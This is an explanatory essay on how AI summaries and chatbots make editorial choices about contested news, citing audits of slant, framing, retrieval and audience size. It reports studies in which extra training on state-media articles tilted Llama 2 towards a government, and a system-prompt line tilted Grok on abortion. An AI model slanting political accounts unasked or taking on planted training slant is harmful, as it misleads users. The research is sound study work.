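# Editorial choices in AI summaries and their effect across a billion users

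## What does a model decide when it summarises a contested issue?

Large language models are AI systems that generate text. In chatbots, search engines and web browsers, they condense news articles and answer questions about politics for a very large public. Search rankings and social media feeds mostly influence which articles people see, but a language model writes the text they read. This involves choices that the facts don't settle, such as what to include, what to put first and what to call things. These are editorial decisions, whether or not anybody intended them. For this reason, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) call the summary tools in web browsers "editorial intermediaries" in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*.

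### One article, two summaries

Take a short news article about a city that does not exist.

> Eastmere's city council voted 6–5 on Tuesday to cap yearly rent increases at 3 per cent in buildings more than 15 years old. Rents in the city have risen 31 per cent since 2021. The tenants' union, which collected 18,000 signatures for the cap, said the policy would keep families in their homes. The Property Owners' Association said it would challenge the cap in court. Economists who studied the plan for the council estimated that it would save the average renting household $1,100 a year and reduce the number of rental flats by 5 per cent over ten years, because some owners would sell. Two members who voted against the cap had proposed rent vouchers for poorer tenants instead.

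Summary A:

> Eastmere will protect tenants in older buildings from rent rises above 3 per cent a year. Rents in the city have climbed 31 per cent since 2021. The measure, which drew 18,000 signatures, should save the average renting household $1,100 a year. Landlords have said they will sue.

Summary B:

> Eastmere's council has narrowly approved rent control, by six votes to five. The policy should shrink the city's stock of rental flats by 5 per cent over ten years, and property owners plan to challenge it in court. Two members who voted against it had proposed vouchers for poorer tenants. The tenants' union says the 3 per cent limit will keep families in their homes.

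The article supports every sentence in both summaries, but Summary A gives the impression of a city acting on a housing problem, and Summary B gives the impression of a divided council passing something costly. The table lists the choices that separate them. It also lists three that arise when someone asks a chatbot a question instead of giving it an article: whether to answer, where to look, and whether to give a verdict.

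| Choice | In the rent-cap case |
|---|---|
| Whether to answer at all | A chatbot can answer "Is the rent cap a good idea?", decline, or show links |
| What to select and omit | A omits the loss of flats and the vouchers; B omits the 31 per cent rise and the $1,100 saving |
| What comes first | A opens with protection for tenants, B with the close vote |
| Which label to use | A has "protect tenants" and "landlords"; B has "rent control" and "property owners" |
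| Which claims to attribute and which to state as fact | A gives the saving as a plain forecast and never mentions the economists; B does the same with the loss of flats, and reports the benefit to families only as the union's claim |
| How much room each side gets | Opponents get seven words in A; supporters get fifteen in B |
| Tone | "Protect" and "climbed" make A sympathetic; "narrowly" and "shrink" make B doubtful |
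| Which sources to draw on | A model with web access may consult the tenants' union, a review by economists, or neither |
| Whether to give a verdict | A last line could call the cap sensible or mistaken, or there could be no such line |

Google decides for each query whether to place an AI Overview, its machine-written answer, above the search results. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), it did so for 93.8 per cent of searches about politicians, 12.7 per cent of searches about topics that had been trending for more than five days, and 4.8 per cent of searches about topics that had begun trending more recently.

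The choice of sources is also easy to observe. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A model's training ends long before polling day, so it has to search the web for anything current, and Miyazaki and Thompson describe the wording of those searches as the model's first editorial decision. Anthropic's Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT hardly ever searched for polls and looked for positions instead. About a quarter of the pages that GPT cited were government websites and almost a fifth were the candidates' own, while more than half of the pages that Claude cited were news. Voters who ask Claude are therefore more likely than those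 who ask GPT to hear who is ahead, and less likely to hear what the candidates propose.

Outright verdicts seem to be rare, at least on voting. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports on a test in which judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate. A developer can almost completely stop a model from giving verdicts, but the model still makes the other eight choices.

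### Framing and factual error

Together, such choices make some aspects of an issue stand out and one reading seem natural, even when the facts are the same. Researchers call this effect framing. The idea has two main sources, which differ in a way that matters for news.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) defined a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved in a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms and habits. Their best-known experiment asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both options save 200 people on average, and 72 per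 cent of the students took the certain one. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. In the certain programme 400 people would die, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group took the certain option, although its outcome was the same in both versions.

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that best fits journalism. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Framing can be used to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Summary A, the problem is rising rent and the remedy is the cap. In Summary B, the cap causes the problem, a shrinking stock of flats, and the remedy is the vouchers that the council passed over.

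In the disease experiment the facts stayed identical, so the reversal shows that people were inconsistent. The nearest equivalent in Eastmere would be to write that 95 per cent of the flats will remain instead of that 5 per cent will go. Most news framing is of Entman's wider kind, in which two texts select different facts about the same event. A reader who becomes more favourable to the cap after Summary A, or less favourable after Summary B, may be reasoning well from the facts provided. Entman therefore treats omission as seriously as inclusion. He also warns that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not challenge it. The landlords' seven words at the end of Summary A are one such fact.

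A single word can carry a whole frame. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a writer who uses another one risks seeming less credible or even failing to make the subject clear. Models supply labels, but they also respond to them, so an answer may repeat the frame of the user's question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested this by keeping a political question the same and changing only its contested term, much as one might ask about "tenant protections" or "rent control". All seven of the open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, shifted their answers towards the side that uses the term. On average, the shift was nearly three-quarters as large as the one produced by a politically loaded premise.

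Factual errors differ from editorial choices and are much easier to check. Xia and colleagues collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from three browsers, split each summary into sentences, and had a model mark every sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it. This procedure catches errors such as a summary saying that Donald Trump had not tried to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, when the article reported "few attempts". It would find almost nothing wrong with either account of Eastmere.

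The same audit includes summaries that changed an article's framing without introducing an error. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries, in all three browsers, did. In most cases the summaries had condensed the claims and weakened the hedging. In one case only the order of events changed. The article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it had started, while the summaries began with the outbreak. Another article, about a proposal to send Americans cheques from the savings made by the government's cost-cutting drive, spent 20 paragraphs on the arithmetic and on quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with the flat statement that the cheques were almost certainly not coming.

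Changes to attribution can be errors or editorial choices. When two people have said different things, a summariser may save space by crediting both with both statements. Xia and colleagues count this as an error, and it was the most common kind in the 90 summaries they checked by hand. Dropping the attribution altogether, as both Eastmere summaries do with the economists, is usually not an error, even though it changes how certain a forecast sounds.

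A single framed summary is little evidence of how a model usually writes, since any summary has to leave something out. Slant is a consistent lean towards one side of a contested issue, so it becomes visible only across many texts. A model has a slant on housing, for example, if most of its summaries of a hundred rent disputes resemble Summary A. Users sometimes request slant, as the tenants' union might if it wanted a paragraph like Summary A for its newsletter. Unrequested slant is called latent bias, and it is harder to notice because the user has no reason to look for it. Judging whether a text is slanted also requires some idea of what an even one would look like, and people disagree about that.

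### Where in the system a choice can arise

A language model is only one part of a chatbot or summary button, and four of the product's parts can each tilt a summary towards one side.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In doing so, it learns which phrases commonly go together. If most writing about measures like Eastmere's uses the words "rent control", the model will readily use that label.

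Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. People or another AI system grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The preferences can be implicit in thousands of ratings or set out in a written document. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023) argues for writing them down because explicit values are easier to understand and adjust. Instructions at this stage can cover even single words. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, writes in the Taipei Times (2026) that after Donald Trump's second inauguration Apple changed its AI training instructions to avoid labelling supporters of his MAGA movement "radical" or "extreme".

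The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model with each request and that the user usually does not see. Elon Musk's company xAI included a line in the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A company can change the system prompt without retraining the model, because the prompt takes effect while the model is writing.

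Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use while it answers. It accounts for much of the difference between GPT and Claude on the Senate races, and in Eastmere it would determine whether the economists' estimate reached the model. Faddoul adds a fifth part, safety filters, which can block a question before it gets to the model or alter the answer afterwards.

Together the parts produce the system's defaults, meaning what it does when the user has given no instruction on the point. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or outside developers can override. Anyone can ask for a summary that starts with the landlords' case, but a person who just presses a browser's summary button gives no instructions, so the defaults determine everything in the table.

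### How a model differs from an editor

A newspaper editor faces the same nine choices, and nobody expects newspapers to be free of framing. A model's position differs in other respects.

An AI system applies the same set of habits for everyone who uses it. A newspaper addresses its own readers and its rivals frame the day's news differently, whereas Anthropic has written one constitution for all its mainline, general-access Claude models, whoever is asking and wherever they live. The same habits can still produce different text. Tameez reports that ChatGPT's answers differed in structure when its memory of the user was switched on. Habits can also differ between companies' models. In the Senate study, most pairs of models shared fewer than one source in ten.

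The choices are also rarely signed or visible, whereas a newspaper has bylines, a masthead and usually a known political line. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* (2026) compares an AI Overview to a camera viewfinder, which leaves out part of the scene, though the user can hardly see the Overview's frame. Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, typically introduces its text as a clear, concise summary, but occasionally replaces "concise" with "neutral". Xia and colleagues found this substitution in 6.6 per cent of its summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and in 1.9 per cent of those favourable to Democrats. No individual reader could have noticed the pattern, which emerged only when researchers compared summaries of several hundred articles of each kind.

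Finally, an update changes a model's summarising habits for all users at once. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that one company's unannounced product decision can sharply reduce how much Reddit, the discussion site, contributes to the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, and that they have almost no way of knowing. When a newspaper changes its line, readers can compare it with old editions, but few users keep last month's AI answers, and fewer still would think to run the same article through the system again.

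In September 2025, Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the moral weight of his work. "I don't actually worry about us getting the big moral decisions wrong", Altman replied, though he added that the company might get those wrong too (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). He said he lost most sleep over "the very small decisions we make" about a model's behaviour, because the model talks to hundreds of millions of people and a slight difference therefore has a big impact. *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) lists such decisions as when the model refuses a question, how it frames an answer and when it pushes back. Altman's own example was ChatGPT's cadence and overuse of em dashes, which people had already picked up in their own writing. He gave no figure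 for the impact on what people think.

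## How many people read what models write about public affairs?

When Altman spoke of hundreds of millions of people in September 2025, he meant ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says that over 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT each week, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report of December 2026. Google's AI Overviews reach even more people. Google reported 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), raised the figure to 2.5 billion the following May in *I/O 2026*. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, passed a billion monthly users in October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

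| Product | Users | Period | Date of figure | How people come to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 | They open it |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | They open it |
| AI Mode, Google's conversational search | Over 1 billion | Monthly | May 2026 | They switch to it from ordinary search |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | It sits inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger |
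| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion | Monthly | May 2026 | Google puts them above the search results |

The figure for Meta AI is the oldest and probably the least useful. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives 3.64 billion daily users across Meta's apps and more than 10 million North American accounts for Muse, Meta's new AI agent, but no count for Meta AI.

These rows can't be added together to get a total, because many people use several of the products. Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable either. Somebody who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count out of four, so Gemini's weekly audience must be smaller than its monthly one, and ChatGPT's monthly audience must be larger than 1.2 billion. Pichai also did not define what counts as "using" an AI Overview, and a person can scroll past one without reading it.

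Most of this use goes through very few systems. Rijo cites figures from the measurement company Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. ChatGPT's share of all prompts fell from 70 per cent in January 2026 to 50 per cent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 per cent. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels, but if the figures are roughly right, the two together still handled four in five prompts in June.

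Most people also use the free versions. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and since October Gemini's free accounts have been limited to Flash-Lite, a light model, while the stronger models require a subscription. Researchers who test a company's best model may therefore be studying summaries that most of the public never sees.

### Summaries that people ask for and summaries that they are given

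People who open ChatGPT have chosen to use an AI, but someone who searches Google for a politician's name may get an AI Overview when they only want a link. The audience for AI Overviews therefore includes people who distrust AI or have no interest in it, and they get whatever the system produces by default.

Several other products put a model's words in front of people who were doing something else. Apple's phones can condense a stack of notifications into a line or two. On X, when one user asks Grok to explain a post, anyone who scrolls through the replies can read the explanation. Ask YouTube, which Google began testing in May 2026, answers a question with a selection of videos and jumps to the part of each that it treats as most relevant. Choosing which part of a speech or interview to show is an editorial decision, even if the model writes very little. Browser summaries are a partial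 exception, since the reader chooses the article and requests the summary, but may never read the article.

The distinction is getting harder to draw. In July 2026, Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) described the two and traditional search as becoming a single product. Google has also announced "information agents". Once a subscriber sets one up, it looks for news on a subject around the clock, and the subscriber does not choose the individual reports.

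Chatbots are taking over some of the work of search engines. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said in November that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The figure is best treated as a rough sign that people now use ChatGPT to look up current matters on a large scale.

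### How much of this concerns news or politics?

Probably only a small share of users read what models write about public affairs, although nobody outside the AI companies can measure this well. OpenAI's usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages by topic with an automatic classifier. About a quarter sought information, a category that includes current events, people, products and recipes. The study has no separate category for news or politics.

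Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed people in six countries in the summer of 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. They found that 34 per cent of respondents had used a generative AI system in the previous week, but only 6 per cent had used one to get news, double the share of a year earlier. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 9 per cent of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes.

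Far more people see AI summaries they didn't request. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 54 per cent had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the previous week. In Pew's 2025 survey, 65 per cent of US adults said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results. People may not notice such summaries or may misremember them, but Pew's browsing records show a similar result. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reports that 58 per cent of the about 900 adults whose browsing Pew followed in March 2025 made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary.

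None of these figures separates politics from other topics, so a search for a recipe counts as much as a search for a candidate. The survey questions about news are too narrow, because someone who asks a chatbot whether rent control works is reading about a contested issue but might not call that getting the news.

### What an Overview does to the click

An AI Overview links to its sources, so a reader can check it against them. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), shows how often people do. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their browser, fewer than the roughly 1,500 planned in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

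Every participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension also removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode for every search. Over 95 per cent of the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behaviour to suit the experiment.

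The extension detected when Google would have shown an Overview, even for participants whose Overviews it hid. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without the summary. PPC Land gives the results from the June 2026 revision of the paper. Google produced an Overview for 41 per cent of searches. Participants made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it, so the Overview reduced clicks by 39.8 per cent. The first version of the paper, from April, reported a reduction of 38 per cent. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced an Overview anyway, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference.

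The share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside site rose from 54 to 73 per cent when an Overview appeared. Agarwal and Sen report this as an increase of 34.5 per cent, but the absolute figures are more informative because they show that more than half of these searches ended without a visit even when there was no Overview. Presumably people found what they needed in the list of results, rephrased the query or gave up. The Overview kept people from visiting a site in about one in five searches.

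The effect seems to depend heavily on position. More than 87 per cent of the Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and only these had a measurable effect. But Google decides where each Overview goes, so the kinds of search may also differ between the two positions. Links inside the Overviews did little to make up for the lost visits, drawing only about 8 per cent of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen's account of the work for ProMarket.

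In the April version, hiding the Overviews added 0.18 clicks per search among participants aged 37 (the median) or younger and 0.32 among older ones, so older people appear to rely more on the summary. The effect was also larger for participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools.

People searched equally often with and without the Overviews, and both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for the quality of its information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the search. The ratings also mean that readers who saw only the summary didn't feel less informed than those who went on to the sources. The experiment did not test whether they actually were.

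Participants also made fewer outside clicks in AI Mode, at 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 on the normal page across all searches. This evidence is weaker because many people assigned to AI Mode dropped out or installed another extension to get round it, and those who stayed were probably the ones who minded it least.

Pew's browsing data show a fall in clicks similar to the one in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but a different overall level of clicking. Pew's panel clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI summary and in 15 per cent of searches without one. Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Searches that trigger a summary do differ from those that don't, and Pew could not separate that difference from the effect of the summary. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem through random assignment, so their estimate of the effect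 is better. However, their study covered only desktop users and excluded anyone with little recent browsing, so the share of searches that end without a click may well be higher than 73 per cent among the general public.

This matters for framing because a reader could discover from the source what the summary left out. Summary A of the Eastmere article omits the loss of flats and the vouchers, so someone who reads it and doesn't click through has no sign that either existed and knows only the summary's account of the vote. Agarwal and Sen did not report news or politics separately, so their results don't rule out that people click more often when the subject is contested. A search without a click also doesn't prove that the person read the Overview.

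### From a billion users to the readers of a contested issue

Estimating how many users read political summaries requires some guesswork, but the experiment helps limit it. People in the group with normal search results averaged 98 searches in two weeks, or 49 a week. With Overviews appearing on 41 per cent of searches, they saw about 20 a week, and about 15 of those searches ended without a visit to an outside site.

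If one Overview in a hundred concerns a contested public issue and such searches are spread evenly, a person who sees 20 Overviews a week has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one on such an issue, and a person who sees five has a 5 per cent chance. The table rounds these to a range of 5 to 20 per cent. For ChatGPT, the table uses the Reuters Institute's finding that 34 per cent of people used AI in a given week and 6 per cent got news from it, which is a little over one user in six.

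| Step | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| See an AI Overview in a given month | Over 2.5 billion | Google's count |
| See one in a given week | 1.5–2 billion | Guess |
| See one about a contested issue in that week | 75–400 million | Guess: 5 to 20 per cent of the row above |
| See one and visit no outside site | 55–290 million | The guess above, multiplied by the measured 73 per cent |
| Use ChatGPT in a given week | Over 1.2 billion | OpenAI's count |
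| Use it for news in that week | About 210 million | Estimate from a six-country survey in 2025 |
| Read its account of a contested issue in that week | 100–200 million | Guess: half to nearly all of the row above |
| Read a model's account by either route | 100–600 million | Sum of guesses; the low end assumes complete overlap, the high end none |

The result depends most on the assumption that one Overview in a hundred is about public affairs. If the true share were one in a thousand, the estimate for search would fall to between 8 and 40 million people, and ChatGPT would account for most of the total. Political searches also cluster among people who follow politics closely, so fewer people read the summaries, but each reads more of them. The estimate may also be too low, because the table leaves out Gemini, Meta AI, browser summaries and the explanations on X, and because the share of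 political questions is bound to be well above its average in the week of a national election.

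## Where do the choices come from?

A slanted account of the Eastmere vote could come from the model's training data, its post-training, its system prompt or the pages it retrieved. The text could look the same in each case, so nobody can identify the cause by reading it. The most convincing studies change one part of a system, keep the rest constant and compare the output. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but rarely with commercial products.

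### The texts a model learned from

Pretraining can teach a model opinions as well as labels. If most documents about rent caps praise them, the model becomes more likely to continue a text about rent caps with praise, even though nobody has told it that they are good.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political balance of the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers sampled 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents took a political side. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one.

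The same researchers asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They compared the answers with the positions in the training data across eight policy areas, such as migration and the environment, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each correlation uses only eight data points. The pretraining datasets are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match another model's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues caution that the figures don't show what would happen if somebody changed the data.

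Two experiments did change it. In the first, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from Wikipedia and another on political articles from Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia that xAI produces with Grok. It then had the models discuss politics with users of different political profiles and recorded how often each model adopted the user's view. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Only the training text differed between the two copies, so the text must have caused the reversal.

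In the second experiment, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or co-ordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents. These make up 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese text, but the share reaches 24 per cent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. A source that makes up a tiny part of a dataset can therefore supply much of what a model learns about one subject.

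To test the effect, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional articles of this kind. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese about China's politics. The change carried over to other languages, particularly those with similar writing systems.

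Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers compared languages instead. They asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, working blind, rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. State media in the training data would explain both results, but the texts available in each language differ in many other ways, and the comparison between countries is only a correlation.

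The mix of state media in text collected from the web is also changing. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a collection of web text widely used to train models. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages, while most controlled outlets did not. Part of the rise depends on the 2025 classification, which counts Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

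State media of every kind made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, so English-language models have plenty of other material. Speakers of smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which make up 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian web text in the collection and 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur.

### The judgements used in post-training

If graders prefer a certain tone or structure across thousands of sample answers, post-training makes the model use it routinely, even on subjects the graders never saw.

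*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after post-training. The earlier version completed "Medicare for All would" with a claim that the policy would be a disaster for the American people, and "Donald Trump's presidency was" with a claim that it was a disaster for the environment. It seems to have continued in whichever partisan voice usually follows such words. The post-trained version described the health policy neutrally and listed key aspects of the presidency. It gave balanced answers to all the political prompts in a set of 84.

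Tam also examined the model's internal activity and, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, found a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language. The pattern remained after post-training, but the prompts' scores on it covered less than a quarter of their former range, and it had largely stopped affecting the text. Anyone who can manipulate the model's internals can still use the pattern to produce partisan writing. Tam argues that a model that infers its user's politics might also use it this way, without anyone manipulating its internals.

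Post-training can also strengthen a lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the first dataset used in OLMo 3's post-training contained fewer political documents than the pretraining data, but its left-leaning documents outnumbered its right-leaning ones by more than six to one. Its positions were also stronger on five of the eight policy areas. However, the model's answers already leaned the same way before post-training, so in this one case post-training seems to have reinforced a lean that pretraining had created.

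The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree, while Tam let the model finish a sentence in its own words. A model can list both sides when it writes freely and still choose the progressive option when a questionnaire rules out "it depends". A summary is closer to free writing, so a model's score on a political questionnaire is a poor guide to how it would describe the Eastmere vote. Even in a balanced format, the model chooses which arguments to list and which to put first.

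### The system prompt

Every word of a system prompt affects which words the model is likely to write next, so an instruction that mentions no political subject can still tilt political answers.

The best evidence comes from X, where users can press "Explain this post" to get a few bullet points of background from Grok. X inserts the post's address into a fixed template, which serves as a system prompt because the company writes it and users don't see it in use. X has published the template, so outsiders can run it with and without particular lines. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute, did this for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a larger study that also tested how models edit people's posts.

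The researchers chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from a research collection of tweets about abortion, taking at most one from each account and only posts that were still on X. They sent each post to Grok five times, using the template and giving Grok access to web and X searches. Each reply contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as favourable to abortion, opposed to it or neutral, using 15 labelled examples as a guide.

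When a post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it, 10 per cent opposed it and the rest were neutral. When a post was pro-life, a majority of the claims supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. After accounting for the fact that claims about the same post tend to be similar, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 38.

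X's instructions may not have caused that gap. Grok may have found it easier to support the points in the pro-life posts, or its training may have favoured them. The researchers therefore removed the template's four guidelines one at a time.

| Guideline, in short | What happened when it joined the other three |
|---|---|
| Include only context that is relevant and surprising, informative or entertaining | More neutral claims |
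| Avoid stating the obvious | No significant increase in both forms of imbalance |
| Provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", but remain objective | Many more pro-life claims, fewer pro-choice and neutral ones |
| Use scientific studies and data, and be critical of sources | Fewer neutral claims |

"Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who disapproves. The third guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points, with an interval of 11 to 28. No other guideline significantly increased both Grok's tendency to back pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones and its tendency to contradict pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones. Without it, neither imbalance was statistically significant, although a sample of 78 posts could easily miss a small imbalance. The posts were the same with and without the guideline, so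 differences between pro-choice and pro-life posts can't explain its effect.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Presumably Grok had learned from its training data to treat pro-choice views as the mainstream. If so, the slant came from the guideline and the training together, and the same guideline might produce the opposite slant on a subject where the mainstream view is conservative. Nobody has tested this, because the audit covers only one subject and posts from 2016. The audit also recreated the feature through xAI's service for developers, so the live button may behave somewhat differently.

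In the university's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) trace the imbalance to the guideline's words about mainstream narratives. But the experiment removed the whole guideline, so its request for "based" insights may account for some of the effect.

### Retrieval

When a model searches the web, its account depends on who has published on the subject and which of those pages the search system selects. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues supplied models with articles from one country's state media, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which governments direct at foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

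The most detailed evidence on a commercial product is in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they took popular searches in 19 categories from Google's American trends page. They entered 55,393 of these queries into Google, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the results. Google answered 7,583 of them with an AI Overview, and these Overviews contained 61,212 links.

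Nearly 30 per cent of the domains that the Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Google evidently selects sources for Overviews differently from how it selects the results underneath, although it says Overviews draw on "top web results". A reader who scrolls down to check an Overview may therefore find different publishers from those the model used.

The different selection isn't necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues scored news domains for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pages that the Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first-page results. Half of the first-page links led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14 per cent of the Overviews' links. But the first three results, which readers are most likely to notice, scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. The scale covers only about half of the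 first-page links and 60 per cent of the Overviews' links.

The researchers then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 11 per cent as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 per cent. One Overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit.

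Human annotators agreed with the checker on 98 of 100 verdicts, but the checker could not read social media posts or videos. If those posts and videos supported every claim they might have, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. The share in the politics category was 6.3 per cent before this adjustment. An unsupported claim may still be true, but it suggests that the model drew on its training data or another Google database, so improving the sources wouldn't give complete control over the answer.

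Outsiders can also publish pages for models to find. Political groups in the United States run websites that look like local newspapers. For instance, The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator, but readers can't tell that from the sites' names. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving twelve such sites, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026.

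Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. The share of answers citing a partisan site ranged from 29.2 per cent for Grok to 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a larger test could easily produce a different ranking.

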